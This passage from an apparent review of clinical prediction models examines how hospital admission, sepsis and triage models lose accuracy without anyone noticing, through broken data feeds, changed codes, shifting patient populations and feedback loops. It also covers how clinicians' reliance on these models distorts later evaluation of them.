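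The arithmetic is similar for an admission score. Suppose clinicians consult it for one patient in five, one in ten of the scores they consult is badly misleading, and they follow half of those. For every 1,000 patients, they would consult 200 scores, of which 20 would be badly misleading, and make ten bad decisions as a result. Average length of stay would not reveal those ten decisions, and a survey of how often staff use the tool would make it seem that they hardly rely on it.

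Measures to get staff to use the scores could raise that number. Leiden could put the scores inside the patient record, tie a provisional bed booking to a high score and give a coordinator the power to act on it. Staff would then see far more of the scores, including the wrong ones, and a wrong score would have consequences before anyone had checked it. For bed requests, the harm would mostly be wasted preparation. If a hospital made the same changes to a score that helps to decide who can go home, low use would no longer limit the harm from its errors.

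## How deployed models fail without being noticed: cases and observational studies

A model that was accurate when a hospital installed it can become less accurate without any visible change on the screen. Its data feed may break, the codes in the record may change, different patients may arrive, or doctors may change whom they admit. Researchers use the term "dataset shift" for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. A model can also perform poorly for one group of patients from the start, even if its average performance is good.

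A fault cannot produce an obviously impossible score, because the last step of the calculation turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Many models also accept blank inputs, so missing data do not stop them. Clinicians can't easily tell from one patient's outcome whether a score was wrong. If a patient who scored 0.2 is admitted, the model may be broken, or the patient may be one of the 20 in 100 who are admitted at that score when the model works correctly.

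Several of the clearest cases involve alerts, infection models and other hospital software that depend on the same patient records as an admission model.

### Data that stops arriving or arrives late

*A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* describes a hospital that used an automated alert to find patients who might need a rheumatologist. The alert needed the level of a certain antibody as a number in the record. In December 2023, part of a laboratory machine broke, and an outside laboratory measured the level instead. Its results came back as scanned documents, which the alert could not use. Over about eight weeks, staff had to process 305 patients by hand, 69 of them at high risk.

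The team noticed the failure because its daily report stopped listing new patients. This was easy to see because the alert depended on one result and stopped completely without it. If an admission model with dozens of inputs had lost one of them, it would have kept scoring every patient, but less accurately.

Partial failures are harder to spot. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* describes software that checked prescriptions for blood thinners every morning. After an upgrade to the record system in May 2024, it could no longer check new prescriptions but still sent notifications about older ones, so the only outward sign was a drop in notifications.

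Even when staff notice a problem, they may struggle to convince others. In *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, staff reported that infusion pumps had stopped picking up the drip rate from electronic orders. They correctly suspected recent software upgrades, but others dismissed the idea until the pumps' data showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 over the previous two months.

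Data can also arrive too late to be useful. *A Patient-Centered Information System (myED) for Emergency Care Journeys* describes a system that shows emergency patients what to expect during their visit. In a pilot at a children's emergency department, laboratory tests for 75 per cent of 1,469 patients appeared in the database only once completed. Until then, a child whose blood was already in the laboratory looked the same in the database as a child who needed no tests. In such a department, the Dutch model that relied heavily on test orders would score the child awaiting results too low.

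### Research data and the live feed

Scoring live patients is harder than scoring finished records, partly because some entries are made late or corrected afterwards. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measures how much accuracy a model loses for this reason and how much it loses as time passes.

Researchers at the University of Michigan trained a model to predict which hospital inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. They used records of hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, taken from a research database that receives most records between a day and a week late. In a shadow evaluation from July 2020 to June 2021, the model scored inpatients daily using a live data feed. The researchers later scored the same patients again using records from the research database.

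| Period | Source of data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The passage of time raised the AUC by 0.005 (the difference between the first two rows) and the live feed lowered it by 0.016 (the difference between the last two), for a total fall of 0.011. However, only 188 of the 26,864 patients in the live year caught the infection, and the confidence interval for the total change runs from a loss of 0.056 to a gain of 0.033, so the live feed may have had no effect.

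The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Time accounted for most of the increase in this score, about 0.023 of 0.026. The model ranked patients usefully, but its scores were far too high to use as probabilities in either year, although Ötles and colleagues call its calibration fair. Because so few patients caught the infection, a model that gave every patient a score of zero would have had a Brier score of only about 0.007.

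Medication histories seem to have caused much of the performance loss from the live feed. When the researchers replaced the live histories with the research version for the first half of the year, the AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.787. Doctors often cancel or change drug orders after entering them, so the team switched to recording the drugs that patients received. The two data systems had also translated the same ward codes differently, a problem the hospital could fix by using the same program for both.

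The live system failed to run on 10 of the 356 days, and a fault in the feed of admissions and transfers delayed some data between mid-December and February. For 46 patients, the highest score from the live feed and the highest from the research database differed by more than 0.5. Most of these patients had been in hospital on many of the days when the system failed. An error of that size could completely change a patient's care, but errors in 46 of 26,864 patients hardly affect an AUC.

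Mayo Clinic's admission model also lost some accuracy when it went live in Rochester. Its AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.84 in development, according to *Real-Time Performance of a Machine-Learning Model for Admission Prediction*. The team reported technical difficulties in moving the model's inputs into the live record. But the training data came from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, so changes over time could also explain the drop.

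### Codes that change their meaning

A data feed can keep working after the meaning of its values has changed. *From compute to care* describes CHARTwatch, an early warning system for patients on a general medicine ward. During its shadow evaluation, the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that heart muscle releases when it is damaged. The new test reported results on a different scale, so the developers had to convert them. Without the conversion, the model would have processed the new results as if they were on the old scale and still produced a risk score for every patient.

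Faulty lists of codes can have the same effect. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine faults in alert software, all involving the code for how a patient takes a drug. A common mistake was to include routes by which the drug never reaches the bloodstream in useful amounts, so antibiotic eye drops could count as treatment for pneumonia. Some faults caused false alerts, which clinicians can notice and complain about, while others suppressed alerts that clinicians needed, leaving them no sign that an alert was missing.

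A model can also fail when hospitals add a category that didn't exist when it was trained. During the pandemic, hospitals added "COVID-19" to the list of complaints that staff choose from when a patient arrives. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, point out that a model trained earlier would treat this entry as a missing complaint. It would then score a breathless patient with COVID-19 using age, vital signs and other data, but not the reason for the visit.

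### Different patients: Southampton in 2020

Duckworth and colleagues studied how the pandemic affected an admission model built for Southampton General Hospital in England. They trained it on 40,309 visits from April 2019 onwards, then tested it on 37,367 later visits before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and 4,726 visits between then and the end of April. The tests used past records, and no clinician used the model.

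Far fewer people came to the department after the pandemic began, and the fall was largest among walk-in patients with wounds and other injuries. Those who came were older on average and more likely to need admission. Staff also recorded vital signs for a larger share of them. The model's AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, a small but statistically significant loss.

The model's average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across all thresholds, rose during the same weeks, so a hospital watching that measure instead would have thought the model was improving. Because positive predictive value depends on the admission rate, it can rise while the model gets worse. In a hypothetical example, a model flags 75 per cent of the patients whom doctors admit and 20 per cent of those who go home. If doctors admit 30 per cent of all patients, 62 per cent of the flags are right. If the model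 then deteriorates and flags 25 per cent of those who go home, but the admission rate rises to 50 per cent, 75 per cent of the flags are right. The Southampton model also produced more false alarms among patients who went home as it deteriorated.

The AUC was also slow to fall. In the first weeks of March, the weekly AUC was still within its normal range, although the patients and the department's procedures had already changed. The researchers therefore tracked how much each input contributed to the predictions, using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs. The relative contributions of breathing rate and means of arrival rose as the pandemic began. The contribution of the main complaint fell, partly because staff had no COVID-19 category yet and were choosing vague entries such as "unwell adult".

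By tracking inputs, a hospital can look for changes without waiting to learn who was admitted. It is less clear that anyone would have interpreted those changes correctly in March 2020. Duckworth and colleagues selected the inputs that had changed most in hindsight, and the contribution of breathing rate had also risen in December 2019, possibly because of influenza. They also acknowledge that the method cannot formally detect a change in how patients' characteristics relate to admission.

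### When doctors change whom they admit

Suppose a hospital opens a next-day clinic for chest pain, and doctors start sending home patients they used to keep overnight. The model still gives a 60-year-old man with chest pain and normal vital signs a 0.7 probability of admission, because that is how often doctors admitted such men in the past. His data are complete and correctly coded, and patients like him arrive as often as before, so checking the inputs would not reveal that doctors' decisions have changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changes in institutional policy among the causes of faulty alerts, and a model that predicts doctors' decisions is probably more vulnerable to such changes.

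An Australian study illustrates the possible effect over several years. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 visits to a Perth hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it, unchanged, on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 on the earlier data. Over the same period, its average error in predicting daily bed demand rose from 0.04 to 7.42 beds, at a hospital that admitted about 62 patients a day.

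An error of 0.04 cannot be typical of a single day, since chance alone would put that day's total off by several beds. The figure seems to measure how far the predictions were above or below actual admissions over a whole period. If so, this error does not cancel out when a hospital adds up its scores, and an AUC does not measure it.

The records do not show how much of this error came from changed decisions, because the mix of recorded complaints had also changed a lot and the worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19, in early 2022. There is some indirect evidence that doctors had become stricter about admitting patients. Patients became slightly older and more urgent between 2018 and 2023, but the share admitted fell from 31.3 per cent in 2017 to 28.1 per cent in 2022. The unchanged model also wrongly predicted admission for a larger share of the patients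 who went home than it had on the earlier data, as it would if doctors were admitting fewer similar patients.

Retraining the model every three or six months reduced the average bed error to between 4.0 and 4.5 and raised the AUC to about 0.89, but the error still grew over the years. Williams and colleagues suggest this happened because each retraining used all the earlier data, which gave the latest changes little weight.

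### Evidence that models can stay accurate

Mayo Clinic's experience suggests that a deployed admission model need not deteriorate quickly. *Real-World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction Ai Model* covers the most recent six months of use at six emergency departments, which range from a large referral centre to two small rural hospitals. The AUC at each site was between 0.81 and 0.86. The monthly AUC for all sites combined stayed between 0.82 and 0.83, although the departments were changing their working practices. The model in Leiden also remained accurate and well calibrated while staff had access to it.

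This is the most direct evidence about drift in an admission model in use, and it is more consistent with the other studies than it first appears. The Southampton model was stable until the pandemic, and the AUC in Perth stayed steady for years. A model's ranking of patients seems quite robust in ordinary times.

The Mayo result is less informative about calibration, because an AUC would have looked just as good in Perth while the bed forecasts were going wrong. Six months is also a short period, since in Perth the unchanged model performed about as well as the retrained ones in 2018, and the gap was widest in 2022 and 2023. A monthly figure for all six sites mostly reflects the largest. Rochester had 34,038 visits and Lake City had 1,524, so the model could have failed badly in Lake City for a month without visibly changing the combined figure.

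### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a widely used hospital model performing poorly involves predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rather than admission or discharge. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model regularly recalculates a score for each patient and can alert staff when the score is high.

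Wong, Ötles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the sensitivity in the 2021 study as 33 per cent and the positive predictive value as 12 per cent, so the model missed two in three cases of sepsis and raised about seven false alarms for each correct alarm.

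Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. It would, but it would also miss more cases, and the AUC would still be 0.63. The two sides also counted sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

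This model may always have been less accurate in many hospitals than they assumed, rather than losing accuracy over time. Nobody there could tell from the alerts, because some were right, which made the model look useful, and the patients it missed produced no alert. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so some high scores may have come after a doctor already suspected an infection.

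The sepsis model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals, as happens with admission models moved between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. But the Michigan result was not a fluke, because the average AUC in the meta-analysis, which covers 922,754 patients or stays, was 0.65.

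*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the same model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients than three weeks before it, but the number of alerts had risen from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

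Part of that increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients from the total. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14 per cent. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, some of which may have been correct because many COVID-19 patients were extremely ill. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy.

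The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 because nurses complained that there were too many. This possible failure was easy to notice, and the hospital responded within weeks. If an admission score on a tracking board drifted upwards by 0.1 for every patient, staff would have no reason to complain because the score doesn't interrupt their work.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients. The new version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that detected 60 per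 cent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after a prominent study had found it inadequate. Some of these organisations may have tested it locally and found that it worked well enough, which would be consistent with the range of results.

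### Groups hidden by a good average

In a hypothetical emergency department, doctors admit 200 patients and a model flags 140 of them, a sensitivity of 70 per cent. Twenty of the 200 are frequent visitors, and the model flags only four of them (20 per cent), compared with 136 of the other 180 (76 per cent). The overall figure looks respectable and doesn't show this gap. The 16 frequent visitors the model misses get low scores that look like any other low score.

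An evaluation can also exclude a group of patients entirely. The second Epic sepsis model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues' 2026 study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study's AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 therefore don't cover some of the patients who were sickest on arrival, whom an emergency department particularly needs to identify.

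Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas looked for this sort of weakness in large language models. They published their paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, and UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) summarises it. Using emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, they paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked three openly available language models which patient in each pair should have priority. When given neutral clinical information, all three did much better than chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated.

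The researchers then added a detail, of one of 18 kinds, to the record of the patient who would deteriorate, and ran 221,556 comparisons, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4 per cent of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 per cent. The frequent-visitor description did some harm with every model and at both hospitals. Adding race, language or type of insurance caused no consistent harm.

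Stigmatising wording did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more damage than neutral wording. The published examples differ in substance, although the researchers treat them as two ways of saying the same thing. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes someone at immediate risk of overdose and infection. A model that responds to the difference may be responding to facts as well as tone. That makes the result more worrying, because the second patient has more reasons to need urgent care.

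The percentages are the worst results among the models and do not predict how often a live system would go wrong. The researchers added each detail to a patient they already knew would deteriorate, so the test measures how easily a detail can mislead a model, not how common such patients are in a waiting room. Real departments also rank many patients at once. The finding concerns language models, which use the wording of notes in ways a conventional admission model may not.

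*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results for language models in triage. The models handled missing data and changes in the patient population, two of the main causes of silent failure, better than conventional models did, but they also showed biases related to combinations of sex and race. The Dallas team did not consistently find such biases when it added race to a record. The two groups used different tests, so a hospital can't assume that either result will hold for the model it buys.

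### What incident reports can reveal

Staff or researchers found the faults described here when a daily list came up empty, nurses got too many alerts, or a research team compared two copies of the same data. Many hospitals may lack even the simplest checks. In interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, informatics specialists described monitoring as mostly improvised. One, at a major academic medical centre, recalled that about five years earlier they had monitored nothing, and then decided to check at least once a year. With annual checks, a fault could go unnoticed for most of a year.

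Incident systems work better when a fault leads to a recognisable injury or delay. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* draws on investigations of late diagnoses in the US Veterans Affairs health system. Investigators traced some delays to technical faults, including radiology codes that were no longer active and so did not trigger notifications, and a printer that failed to print more than 1,000 test-result letters.

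A late diagnosis would be harder to trace back to an admission score. Suppose a woman with abdominal pain scores 0.08, goes home and returns two days later with a perforated bowel. Reviewers will probably ask what the doctor examined and which tests the doctor ordered. Their report will describe a missed diagnosis without mentioning the model unless the hospital stored the score and someone asks whether the doctor saw it.

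A low number of incident reports about triage and admission models would be weak evidence that they are safe and no evidence of hidden harm, because a department could file no reports either because its model works well or because it never checks the model. The number would be more informative if the department kept every score, recorded who saw it and regularly compared the scores with what happened to the patients, including those who went home.

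## What models and simulations show about reliance and feedback

Few hospitals record who saw an admission score and what they did next, so researchers have used calculations and simulations to estimate the effects of relying on these scores. Most of this work combines real patient records with assumed rules for how clinicians respond to a prediction. Researchers can use this approach to test policies that no hospital has tried and to simulate many rounds of retraining, but the results depend heavily on the assumed behaviour.

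### How much time early bed requests could save

Chen and colleagues estimated the benefit of requesting a ward bed at triage. Their data came from an academic hospital in the southeastern United States, where about 184 patients a day visited the emergency department in 2012 and stayed an average of 356 minutes.

The model starts with one patient in one emergency bed and leaves out everyone who is waiting. Doctors take time S to decide whether to admit or discharge the patient, and the hospital takes time B to prepare a transfer to a ward. Normally the preparation starts after the decision, so an admitted patient occupies the emergency bed for S + B. If staff request the ward bed at triage, the two overlap and the patient leaves after whichever takes longer. The saving is therefore the shorter of S and B. At this hospital S averaged 212 minutes and boarding (B) averaged 235. The model assumes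 that both times follow an exponential distribution, which makes the average saving 1 / (1/212 + 1/235), or about 111 minutes, close to the 119 minutes that Chen and colleagues use for each correct request.

An emergency physician on the team thought it reasonable for ten correct requests to offset one false one. C is then ten times B in the formula p > C / (B + C), where B now means the benefit of a correct request, so the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91.

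That threshold is based on each patient in isolation. When the department is full, freeing a bed sooner also shortens the wait for everyone in the queue. Chen and colleagues add a queue to a second model and prove that a longer queue justifies a request at a lower score. Their recommended policy applies only to patients at acuity levels 1 and 2 and lowers the threshold when people are waiting for an emergency bed. It stops early requests when the hospital is nearly full, because false requests would then delay patients who need a ward.

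A more realistic simulation of this policy included many beds and arrivals that varied by the hour. Allowing an average of one false request a day shortened the average stay by about five minutes, and allowing three shortened it by nearly ten. Saving five minutes per patient would let the department see two or three more people a day. Requesting a bed for every arrival would cut the average stay to 318 minutes but would produce 66 false requests a day.

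The estimated gain was much larger in a simulated six-week surge of patients. With no early requests, the average stay over an 18-week period that included the surge was 543 minutes. It fell to about 500 with one false request a day and to less than 460 with three. However, Chen and colleagues assumed in this scenario that the hospital had expanded from at most 350 ward beds to 400, and they say that their policies would have made no difference without the extra beds.

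The simulation also assumes that ward staff start preparing as promptly for a predicted admission as for a confirmed one. If they wait for confirmation, the benefit disappears. In the Sydney trial that randomised days, doctors made decisions 46 minutes sooner, but patients did not clearly leave sooner. The usual gain of five to ten minutes is therefore best treated as what a hospital might achieve if its staff act promptly on predictions.

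Random errors in the admission scores made no visible difference to the results. When every score was about a tenth too high, the policy produced more false requests and shorter stays. When every score was too low, it produced fewer false requests and longer stays. Chen and colleagues expect managers to notice such errors quickly and correct them. That seems likely for scores that are too high, because ward staff would see requests fall through. Scores that are too low would probably be harder to notice, because some patients would only wait as long as they did before the hospital had a model, which would give nobody a new reason to complain.

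### The combined error of a clinician and a model

A simple formula estimates how often a clinician who uses a model will be wrong:

error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

R is the chance that the clinician follows the model, A is the model's accuracy and p is the clinician's own accuracy. The first term covers decisions in which the clinician follows the model and the model is wrong. The second covers those in which the clinician ignores the model and makes a mistake.

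Suppose a model is right for 85 per cent of patients, a nurse working alone is right for 80 per cent, and the nurse follows the model 70 per cent of the time. The nurse's error rate with the model is then 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.165, or 165 mistakes in 1,000 patients. By this formula, the nurse would make the fewest mistakes, 150 in 1,000, by copying the model every time.

That conclusion follows from the formula's main weakness, its assumption that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. A nurse who can tell when the model is wrong will follow its right advice more often than its wrong advice. The table compares three nurses who all follow the model about 70 per cent of the time and are right 80 per cent of the time when they rely on their own judgement.

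| Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Mistakes per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 165 |
| 77% | 30% | 105 |
| 66% | 95% | 202 |

The second nurse beats both the model and her own unaided judgement, while the third does slightly worse than she would without the model.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses the formula to estimate how accurate a model must be for nurses to use it safely. In this simulation, reliance depends on the model's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. The main version assumes that nurses are always right when they ignore the model. Under that assumption, the model must be about 89 per cent accurate to keep a novice's mistakes on a complex task below 10 per cent.

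The evidence about reliance comes from members of the public, not nurses. In three experiments, 3,502 people recruited online predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to meet again. Reliance rose by only about two percentage points for every ten-point increase in the model's accuracy. This figure is a rough guide because the experiments measured how often people's final answers agreed with the model, which includes people who would have given the same answer anyway. Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds and presents the resulting thresholds as illustrations, not standards.

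In these calculations, the accuracy a model needs depends far more on nurses' ability to spot bad advice than on their general accuracy. To keep a novice's mistakes on complex tasks below 20 per cent, the model must be 78 per cent accurate if nurses are always right on their own, and 82 per cent accurate if they are right only 60 per cent of the time. But if nurses catch half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed, the requirement drops from 78 to 52 per cent. Nobody has measured how well nurses spot wrong admission scores.

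Tajima's simulation also estimates the errors caused by under-reliance. Experienced nurses often ignore the model on simple tasks, so if they are right 80 per cent of the time on their own, they still make mistakes in 8.6 per cent of cases even with a perfect model.

### Hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians cannot easily spot bad advice, a hospital could try to remove it before they see it. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They trained a second model, called an auditor, to recognise when the first model's predictions were likely to be wrong or were highly uncertain. The system hid those predictions from the clinician.

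They tested it on two tasks, using records from Vanderbilt and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At triage, the first model predicted whether a patient would die during the visit or go to intensive care within 24 hours. At the end of the visit, it predicted whether the patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days. They used the recorded acuity levels and dispositions as proxies for the clinicians' unaided judgements.

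The clinicians' responses were simulated. Clinicians always accepted a prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe main complaint. For other patients, they accepted predictions 20 per cent of the time. They changed their minds only when the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected.

The table gives the AUC for each arrangement. The last column has a range because the researchers tested three auditors.

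| Task | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Both, all predictions shown | Both, some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

The model was better than the clinicians at triage, so hiding its predictions lost most of the benefit. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, showing them every prediction made their decisions much worse, and the auditor reversed most of that decline. Clinicians in Boston would still have done better with no model. Vanderbilt was the only site where an auditor produced a better result than any other arrangement, and it beat clinicians alone by 0.009. A hospital where an auditor greatly improves on showing every prediction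 should therefore also consider switching off the original model.

The discharge results need caution for another reason. About half of the patients in both sets of records were counted as returning within 30 days, and the doctors' choice to admit or discharge predicted those returns with an AUC above 0.9. Both figures are surprisingly high, so the recorded outcome may overlap with the decision it is meant to test.

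Brown, Wrenn and colleagues measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups defined by race, age and sex. The auditor did not deny one group the benefit of the model by hiding predictions mainly for that group, as they had worried it might. Hiding some predictions was at least as fair as leaving clinicians to work alone when the model was better than the clinicians, but working alone was as fair or fairer when the clinicians were better.

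The simulation leaves out the most dangerous kind of over-trust, in which a clinician sends a sick patient home because of a falsely low score. This cannot happen in the simulation because its clinicians accept only predictions that raise their concern about a patient. The study also did not test how real staff would interpret a missing prediction. They might ignore a display that is often blank, or assume that any prediction it does show is sound.

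### How over-trust makes a model look better

When staff follow wrong scores, they also change the records that a hospital would use to detect the errors. At the 0.30 threshold in the Mount Sinai study, the model flagged 227 patients in every 1,000, and doctors who had not seen the scores admitted 138 of them. If a hospital displayed the flags and doctors admitted 30 of the other 89 because of them, the records would count those 30 as correct predictions. Positive predictive value would rise from 61 to 74 per cent and sensitivity from 71 to 75 per cent, though the model had not improved.

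Low scores can have a similar effect. Doctors admitted 57 patients whom the model had not flagged. If they had instead sent 20 of those patients home because of the low scores, the records would show 20 correct predictions of discharge. Sensitivity would rise to 79 per cent, and the share of unflagged patients who needed a bed would appear to fall from one in 14 to one in 21. The model would look safer because it had led doctors to discharge people who should have stayed.

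The last two rows of the table add a silent failure, in which the model has become less accurate but doctors follow its errors about as often as before, in roughly a third of cases.

| Per 1,000 visits | Flagged and admitted | Flagged, sent home | Not flagged, admitted | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores influence nobody | 138 | 89 | 57 | 61% | 71% |
| 30 admitted because of a flag | 168 | 59 | 57 | 74% | 75% |
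| 20 sent home because of a low score | 138 | 89 | 37 | 61% | 79% |
| Both | 168 | 59 | 37 | 74% | 82% |
| Worse model, scores influence nobody | 120 | 107 | 75 | 53% | 62% |
| Worse model, both kinds of influence | 156 | 71 | 50 | 69% | 76% |

By the last row, the model has deteriorated, and doctors have admitted 36 patients unnecessarily and sent home 25 who needed to stay. In a department with 200 visits a day, that would be about seven unnecessary admissions and five unsafe discharges daily. Yet a hospital that compared the last row with the first would conclude that its model had improved since launch.

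The figure of one third for the size of the influence is an assumption. In the wound experiment, clinicians agreed with about 39 per cent of wrong recommendations, which makes a third seem possible. In MARS-ED, physicians changed one plan in 644, which would make the distortion negligible. The START pilot may have had this problem on a small scale. Its 16 errors appear to have been flagged patients who eventually went home, so if a doctor admitted a patient unnecessarily because of the score, the pilot would have counted that as a correct prediction.

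The same change in the records could come from good use of the model. The 30 extra admissions might be patients whom doctors would otherwise have sent home by mistake. A hospital cannot tell from dispositions alone whether those admissions were needed. It would also have to know what the doctor intended before seeing the score, or what happened to the patient later.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

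Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe the general version of this problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner than before. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model distinguishes between them as well as before or better.

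They then prove that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions. In their simplified setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. A rise in AUC after launch can mean either harm or benefit, depending on the earlier policy and on whether the predicted outcome is a good one. For instance, a hospital that previously treated nobody might start treating patients at high risk of a heart attack. If the treatment works, it prevents some of the predicted heart attacks and the AUC falls, so a rise in AUC means the treatment has done harm.

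Admission predictions are especially prone to becoming self-fulfilling because the score can directly influence the decision it predicts. A cancer prognosis, by contrast, can make itself come true only if it changes treatment and that change affects survival.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model well calibrated both before and after launch has not changed any outcomes, and conclude that it is useless for making decisions. This offers another way to read the result in Leiden, where the admission model stayed well calibrated while staff seldom opened it. But the conclusion does not apply to a score that only helps a ward prepare a bed sooner, which can save time without changing who is admitted. A hospital should want such a score to stay well calibrated.

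A successful model can also be mistaken for a failing one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the pressure never drops, and the warning is counted as a false alarm. Lenert and colleagues argued in 2019 that the more effective a model and its treatments are, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. The same could happen with an admission score at the Mayo Clinic, where a team looked for patients it could safely send home. Each time the team found a safe alternative to admission for a patient who scored 0.7, the model would seem to have been wrong.

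### Retraining on affected records

Hospitals often respond to a decline in accuracy by retraining the model on recent patients. This worked reasonably well in Perth, but the researchers there simulated it with old records that their model had never influenced. Once a model is in use, it affects the records later used to retrain it.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that does the work of failing lungs. Suppose a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival, and the model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant 9 per cent. That patient and others like them don't get the treatment and die. After the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the model predicts a survival chance of zero for the next such patient, even if the treatment has since improved.

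Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated many rounds of this process with a model that predicted death, using 31,269 intensive-care records from Boston. When the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulated doctor sometimes believed it and switched to palliative care, and the patient then died. The researchers retrained the model on the altered records and reset its threshold each time to keep the false-positive rate at 20 per cent, meaning that it should wrongly flag one in five survivors.

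Despite the threshold, the false-alarm rate rose on unaltered records. Many false alarms counted as correct in the altered records, so the threshold appeared to be working. In one version of the experiment, the AUC stayed stable throughout because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order. In another, the retrained model performed worse than one not updated since 1997.

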